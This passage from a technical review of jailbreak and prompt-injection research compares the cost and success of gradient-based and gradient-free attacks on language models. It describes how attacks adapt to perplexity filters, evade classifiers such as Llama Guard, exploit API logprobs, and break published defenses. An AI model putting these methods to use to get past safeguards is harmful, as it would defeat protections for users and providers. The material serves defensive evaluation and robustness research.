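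### What each kind of attack costs

An attacker who runs the target locally saves very little computation by giving up gradients. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), a paper on measuring robustness with the attacker's computation in mind, gives the cost of one GCG iteration with 128 candidates as

$$c = (128 + \beta)\cdot 2N L_{\text{opt}} + 2N L_{\text{gen}} + 2N_J L_J$$

- $N$ is the number of weights in the target model. Processing one token takes about $2N$ arithmetic operations.
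- $L_{\text{opt}}$ is the number of tokens the model processes for each candidate.
- $\beta$ is the extra cost of computing the gradient, in units of one forward pass.
- $L_{\text{gen}}$ is the length of the answer that the target then generates.
- $N_J$ and $L_J$ are the number of weights in the judge and the number of tokens it reads.

If $\beta$ is 3, the gradient accounts for 3 of the 131 units in the first term, or 2.3%. The paper found that varying $\beta$ from 2 to 4 changed the total by about 1% for large models and 5% for very small ones. If gradients cut the number of evaluations by a third, as they did in the test by Hayase and colleagues, they save far more computation than they use.

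*Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) identifies the loss measurements for 512 candidates as the slowest part of GCG, so attackers who want a faster search do best to reduce the time spent on these measurements. The paper's method uses a much smaller model to screen the candidates first, similar to how GCQ uses its surrogate.

A full GCG run with 256,000 candidates of about 100 tokens each takes around $3.6 \times 10^{17}$ operations on a model with 7 billion weights. Boreiko and colleagues measured a median of $3.4 \times 10^{16}$ operations for random search on Llama-2-7B, about a tenth as many. Random search used longer prompts but needed far fewer evaluations, and the template and stopping rule probably explain much of the difference. White-box attacks can take much longer on harder targets. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking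 Defenses with the Purple Problem*, GCG took an average of 12 hours on one high-end A100 GPU to optimize a suffix.

Computing gradients also takes more memory. In a forward pass, the software can discard most of a layer's activations once the next layer has used them. A backward pass uses them again, so the software has to store or recompute them. Andriushchenko and colleagues give random search's lower memory use as one reason for choosing it, even on open models.

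An attacker who uses an API doesn't have to run the target model but pays for every query, and the price depends on how the attack scores a prompt. Hayase and colleagues measured one target token at a time, so they paid for $pt$ prompt tokens and $t(t+1)/2$ answer tokens to score a prompt of $p$ tokens against a target of $t$ tokens. With a 20-token prompt and an 8-token target, each score required 160 prompt tokens and 36 answer tokens. They attacked 574 strings for $80 in total, using an API feature that OpenAI has since changed.

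Scoring only the first word of the answer takes one query. At an assumed price of $2 per million prompt tokens, 10,000 queries with a 500-token prompt would cost about $10. A search with 250,000 evaluations and a 100-token prompt would cost about $50, if the API returned the necessary scores.

The risk of detection may matter more to many attackers than these prices, because the provider receives thousands of nearly identical prompts that contain the harmful request. A white-box attacker avoids this risk during the search.

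### Results with a perplexity filter

The success rates so far assume that every prompt reaches the model. A provider could first reject text that looks unnatural, and optimized suffixes often look like random characters. A common measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the text surprising. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_{1:i-1})\Big)$$

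where $w_i$ is the $i$-th token. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50.

Nurlanov and colleagues applied such a filter to attacks on Llama 2, with a threshold strict enough to reject 5% of real user prompts. RAILS still succeeded on 38% of requests and GCG on 14%, while BEAST succeeded on 0%. The BEAST result is little evidence of the filter's effect, because BEAST also scored 0% on Llama 2 in their main results, without a filter.

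The difference between RAILS and GCG is smaller when each attack's success with the filter is compared with its own success without it. RAILS kept a little under half of its successes, depending on which unfiltered result is used, and GCG kept about a third. If RAILS could try many saved suffixes for each request, it also had an advantage unrelated to gradients, because only one suffix had to pass the filter and work on the model. These results therefore don't show that gradients inherently produce less natural text.

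Boreiko and colleagues let the attacks adapt to a filter. Theirs estimates the probability of each token from the one before it, using counts from a trillion tokens of text:

$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}, w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})}$$

Here $C(w_{n-1}, w_n)$ is the number of times the two tokens appear in that order, and $C(w_{n-1})$ is the number of times the first one appears. The researchers added 1 to the count of each pair so that an unseen pair wouldn't have a probability of zero. The filter calculates the perplexity of each stretch of eight tokens and rejects the prompt if any stretch's perplexity exceeds the threshold. They set the threshold to let through 99.9% of normal text.

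This filter reduced the success of GCG and random search to nearly zero when the attacks were not adapted to it. Boreiko and colleagues then changed GCG to consider only replacements that pass the filter. They also limited random search to the 100,000 most common token pairs and accepted a change only if the new suffix passed the filter and had a lower loss.

GCG's average success rate recovered to 24%, compared with 28% without a filter, and random search's recovered to 82%, compared with 89%. Both still did better on average than AutoDAN, BEAST and PAIR, which are designed to produce more natural text. Random search doesn't use gradients, so an attack didn't need them to adapt to the filter.

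The filter had a larger effect on Llama-2-7B, where GCG's success rate fell from 36% to 24% and random search's fell from 82% to 63%. In a smaller test on this model, the filter raised the median computation random search needed by about half. With a stricter threshold that rejected 5% of normal text, random search rarely succeeded on more than 25% of requests.

### Images and newer models

Gradients have a clearer advantage when the attacker can change the input in small steps. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024) tested models that convert both text and images into tokens. GCG and an attack that used gradients to adjust an image both took around 100 iterations to succeed.

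In each iteration, GCG tested 512 candidate texts, while the image attack needed only one forward and one backward pass because it could follow the gradient directly. GCG used about 2.6 times as much computation, even though its text was only 20 tokens long and an image took 1,024. The image attack also succeeded more often.

Most of the evidence on text attacks comes from models released in 2023 and 2024, and plain GCG can be a very weak baseline on newer models. In tests by Ciosek and colleagues, it succeeded on 5.0% of HarmBench requests to Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model, and on none of those in JailbreakBench, another test set. A gray-box attack could match these results and still be useless. Even on Llama-2-7B, where GCG succeeded on 17.2% of HarmBench requests, suffixes of random tokens succeeded on 8.1% without any search.

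Improved gradient attacks do better. A revised version of *Faster-GCG* (2024) includes tests on Qwen3.5, a 2026 model. The strongest Faster-GCG variant averaged 78.1% on JailbreakBench and outperformed every other attack in the comparison, including text-only attacks such as PAIR. The paper cautions that these attacks work under different rules. GCG and its descendants change only a fixed number of tokens, while a text-only attack can rewrite the whole prompt at any length.

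*Claudini* compares attacks at equal computation on a 2025 model, but none of these studies runs the same search with and without gradients on a model that recent. Researchers could run that comparison on any open-weight model, but only the developers of a closed model could run it there.

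## What providers can do, and what gradient-free attacks show about defenses

A provider can make gray-box attacks harder without changing the model by limiting the information its API returns. OpenAI changed its API three times between September 2023 and March 2024. Each change affected different attacks, but none made the model better at refusing.

### How OpenAI's interface changed

Until about September 2023, OpenAI's customers could send a prompt with an answer attached and get back the logprob of every token, so an attacker could get the whole loss for a target string in one query. OpenAI then stopped most customers from combining logprobs with "echo", the setting that repeats the prompt in the response. After that, GCQ, the attack by Hayase and colleagues, had to measure the target one token at a time, which took about seven times as many tokens for a 20-token prompt and an 8-token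 target. Honest users lost a quick way to compare two wordings of a prompt or measure how predictable a text was to the model.

In December 2023 OpenAI exposed more information about its chat models' answers. Its guide dated December 20 describes logprobs for up to five candidate tokens at each position. These logprobs let Andriushchenko and colleagues run their random search on GPT-4 Turbo, since they needed only the logprob of "Sure" as the first word.

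The feature also has many ordinary uses. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, a guide to Gemini's equivalent feature, suggests accepting a classification only if the model gives it a probability above a threshold such as 90%. It also suggests having a person review a case when the two most likely labels have nearly equal probabilities.

The third change came in early March 2024, when logit bias stopped affecting the logprobs that OpenAI returned. A user in the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* dates it to March 3 and notes that the bias still influenced which token the model picked. GCQ and PAL could no longer read the logprobs of rare tokens quickly, which left attackers with the slower binary search. Two weeks later, Sitawarin and colleagues added a note to PAL's code warning that the change might affect the attack's success.

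OpenAI made this change in response to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, not to stop jailbreaks. The paper had used logit bias to copy the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. The change also hurt honest users. The user in the forum thread had been using a large bias to fill the list with the tokens of interest, which helps in reading a model's confidence in each option of a multiple-choice question.

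A user in another forum thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, reported that the list of candidates grew from 5 to 20 at about the same time. A longer list is more likely to include "Sure". The March changes therefore hurt attacks that need the logprobs of arbitrary tokens, but they may have slightly helped a random search that needs only one fairly likely token.

### Hiding, rounding or blurring the numbers

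A provider can go further and return no logprobs, as is now usual for reasoning models. This stops an attacker from reading the loss, but the attacker can still count words in sampled answers, ask the model to compare prompts, or optimize on a surrogate. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* argues that providers probably cannot hide the information in logprobs completely in the long run, because customers want it and other settings, such as temperature, can also reveal it.

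The same paper proposes narrower restrictions. A provider could refuse requests that use logit bias and logprobs together, since the combination made the paper's attack ten times cheaper. It could also replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens. Both would preserve many ordinary uses, but neither would affect a search that reads the logprob of "Sure" from the list of logprobs the API normally returns.

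Rounding would hinder that search, at least at first. If an API rounded every probability to the nearest 1%, a customer checking whether a label's probability is above 90% would lose almost nothing. But an attacker whose target word has a logprob of −9 would see 0% until the logprob rose to about −5.3, so the early improvements would be invisible. The protection is weaker if the attacker starts from a template that already makes the word fairly likely.

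A provider could also add random noise, which would force an attacker to repeat and average more queries. To tell which of two prompts has the lower loss, the attacker needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2 z^2 \sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

queries per prompt. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $\delta$ is the true difference in loss, and $z$ is about 2 if the attacker accepts a 2% chance of ranking the prompts wrongly. Noise ten times as large as GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct's natural $\sigma$ of 0.068 would raise the number of queries for a difference of 0.05 from about 16 to about 1,600.

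An attacker could still detect larger improvements despite the increased noise. If two prompts had losses 1 apart, an attacker who queried each once would pick the better one about 85% of the time. The noise would hurt honest users more. If the provider added it to each returned logprob, an answer with a true probability of 99% would appear to fall below a 90% threshold about 44% of the time.

### Limiting and monitoring queries

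An attacker who uses logprobs to guide a search sends thousands of nearly identical prompts. Few honest customers do this, so a provider could limit such queries or investigate the account that sends them.

This requires the provider to recognize that the queries belong together. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* discusses this problem for limits on logit-bias queries. The provider would have to record past queries, and pool them across customers to catch one person using many accounts, which creates privacy risks. The paper also notes that researchers have broken many earlier systems for detecting malicious query patterns.

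Companies that build products on an API can help because they know which of their users sent each request. In June 2026, OpenAI introduced a dashboard that shows these companies their blocked requests by end user, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. The dashboard can reveal a user who keeps triggering blocks if the company sends OpenAI an identifier for each user.

Monitoring is much less useful against attacks that need few queries, such as those that ask the model to compare two prompts. An attacker who optimizes on a surrogate model may send the provider only the finished prompt.

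### Filters and separate classifiers

GCQ's suffixes look like random text, and Hayase and colleagues expected a perplexity filter to detect them. Boreiko and colleagues showed that such filters are less effective when attackers adapt their suffixes. The filters are also poorly suited to detecting attacks written in ordinary language.

Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a perplexity filter in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). They set it to flag 1% of harmless text. They considered this a high error rate, since a service that checked a million harmless documents a day would flag 10,000. The best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. It produced natural sentences, so its text had no unusual spikes in perplexity.

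A separate classifier can assess a text's meaning as well as its likelihood. The provider can use one to check the model's inputs, outputs, or both, without retraining the model. But a classifier is also a machine-learning model, and attackers can search for inputs that it misclassifies. Hayase and colleagues did this with Llama Guard 7B, an open safety classifier from Meta. With 320 queries per string, they found 20-token suffixes that kept 87% of the harmful strings from being flagged. Suffixes of 5 tokens worked for 59%.

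This search used the classifier's scores, so a provider can make it harder by keeping the scores private. That again disadvantages honest customers, who may want the scores to set their own thresholds. Since June 2026, OpenAI has let customers request moderation scores for a prompt and its answer in the same response. These scores give an attacker another graded signal, though they don't necessarily come from the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block requests.

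### Why a failed white-box attack proves little

Researchers usually test a defense by attacking it. A defense that stops GCG, which uses the model's weights, may still fail against attackers with less access. Research on image classifiers had shown by 2018 that defenses can fail in this way.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for a kind of gradient masking. These defenses made the gradient useless to an attacker, but inputs that fooled the classifier still existed.

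Suppose the loss is $(x-1)^2$ and the attacker starts at $x = 0$. Gradient descent moves toward the minimum at $x = 1$. If a defense rounds the loss to the nearest whole number, the rounded loss is constant near $x = 0$, so the slope there is zero and gradient descent doesn't move. But the loss at $x = 1$ is still 0, so an attacker who tries that value will find the minimum.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes three ways in which defenses cause this:

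- **Shattered gradients.** Part of the calculation has no usable derivative, as with rounding, or is numerically unstable.
- **Stochastic gradients.** The defense changes the input or the model at random, so the gradient is different each time.
- **Exploding or vanishing gradients.** The defense runs a network many times in a row, feeding each output into the next run, and the gradient becomes enormous or shrinks to almost nothing.

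Attacks that don't use gradients can expose obfuscated gradients. According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), black-box attacks succeeding while white-box attacks fail is a strong sign of the problem. The absence of such signs is less informative. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticize clearing a defense because it shows none of five common symptoms. They studied defenses that add random noise and found that the five symptoms don't cover every case.

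GCG tolerates bad gradients better than the image attacks did, because it also measures the true loss of each candidate. For text attacks, a loss that misleads the search is a more serious problem than bad gradients, and it also affects gray-box attackers.

Shi and colleagues tested eight defenses on Gemini 2.0 with three attacks, none of which used gradients. For each of the 24 combinations, they compared prompts optimized against the defended model with prompts optimized against the undefended one. In eight combinations, the prompts optimized against the undefended model worked better against the defended model. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defense made the score noisy or uneven, so the search did worse even though successful prompts still existed. They compare this to gradient obfuscation.

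### R2D2 and narrow robustness

Testing a model against only one attack can be misleading. GCG succeeds on only about 6% of requests to R2D2, the open model trained to resist it, while the template that contains an example of an unwanted answer succeeds on 90%.

R2D2's training seems to have given it real resistance to prompts like those it had trained on, but not to a prompt with a different structure. This is a more likely explanation than gradient masking for why an attack without gradients succeeded where GCG had failed. If spoiled gradients had been R2D2's main protection, random search with the standard template should have done much better than the 12% it reached, since it doesn't use gradients.

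In both cases, GCG's failure showed only that one search, starting from one kind of prompt, didn't find a jailbreak. One might still exist, and it might even be easy to find.

### Adaptive attacks on published defenses

In the broadest test of this kind, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*) attacked 12 published defenses, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. They argue that these evaluations were too weak because they used fixed lists of known attacks or ran general-purpose optimizers such as GCG without adapting them to the defense.

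Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack. The first follows gradients. The second trains a language model by reinforcement learning to write attack prompts. The third is a genetic search in which a language model proposes changes to promising prompts. The fourth relies on people, who attacked the defenses in an online competition with more than 500 participants. For each defense, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work.

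| Defense | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark trusted text or repeat the user's request | Search | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized safety prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized safety prompt | Gradients | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Search | 96% |
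| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect attacks with a separate classifier | Search | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects attacks with a separate classifier | Search | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time with a hidden task and compares its actions | Search | 76% |

RPO and Circuit Breakers are defenses against jailbreaks, while the others in the table are meant to stop prompt injections. The attack success rate against MELON rose to 95% when the attacker knew how the defense worked.

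The clearest comparison between methods is on RPO, where gradients made almost no difference. Nasr and colleagues still consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work directly with text. They didn't run every attack on every defense with the same budget, so their results can't be used to rank the methods fairly.

Human attackers succeeded against every defense they faced. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants collectively broke 100% and the automated search broke 69%. A scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it, so the human figure is a poor measure of what one person could do. However, the participants had only limited information and feedback from the system.

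The measured strength of a defense depends heavily on the attack used to test it. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 2% of the time, AutoInject reached 21.9% on the 70B version, and the search by Nasr and colleagues reached 96%. A developer who stopped testing after either of the first two would have greatly overestimated the defense.

Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. They still see some value in detectors, which are easy to deploy and stop unsophisticated attacks.

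### Google's tests of Gemini

Google DeepMind used adaptive attacks both to test a model and to train it. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, an attacker plants an instruction in an email or calendar event and succeeds if Gemini sends the user's private information to the attacker. Beam Search adds random tokens to the instruction and keeps those that make the harmful action more likely. In Actor-Critic, one language model rewrites the instruction and another suggests improvements. Both gray-box attacks use the target's probabilities. TAP also rewrites the instruction but uses only the target's output. The researchers dropped GCG after early tests because Beam Search was more efficient.

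They trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with safe responses. The table shows the effect on attacks that sought a passport number. The tests used the Flash versions of both models, without the additional safeguards in Google's public products.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |
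| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |

Beam Search, which optimized random tokens, almost stopped working against Gemini 2.5, while TAP, which had the least access, remained the most successful attack. R2D2 showed a similar pattern. If Google had tested only Beam Search, Gemini 2.5 would have looked nearly immune.

Testing only with old attacks would also have been misleading. Shi and colleagues took 1,799 test prompts with attacks optimized against Gemini 2.0, which succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The new attacks in the table show that Gemini 2.5 was more vulnerable than the 18% rate suggested.

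The training did help, by an average of 47 percentage points across the six comparisons, and Shi and colleagues saw no noticeable loss of general ability. It was more effective when combined with another defense. A warning placed after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information, cut TAP's success rate in the calendar test to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0. On Gemini 2.5, the same warning cut the rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning also has a drawback, because users sometimes want the model to share private information with someone they trust.

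### Attacks that need no optimizer

Attackers don't need logprobs or gradients if a published prompt already works. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in May 2026 for the nonprofit FAR.AI. The model refused every harmful request when they used no attack. They then tried a jailbreak that had circulated on social media for the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked on 100% of the requests without any changes and took about 15 minutes of effort.

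Two other attacks, which took 45 and 150 minutes to develop, each succeeded 99.6% of the time. The second used prefilling, which DeepSeek's official API allowed. Disabling prefilling would have achieved little while the public jailbreak still worked. DeepSeek could add filters to its own service, but nobody can patch the copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

Some recent models are harder to break. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The testers sent several hundred thousand prompts that combined known jailbreak techniques. They found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that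 finding one with their tools would cost more than $14,000.

FAR.AI attributes the stronger results to more than a year of work on layered defenses. It says the safeguards developers use include refusal training, filters on prompts and answers, and monitoring of a model's reasoning. The estimates apply only to the techniques in its toolkit and to attackers who put in little effort. On some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.
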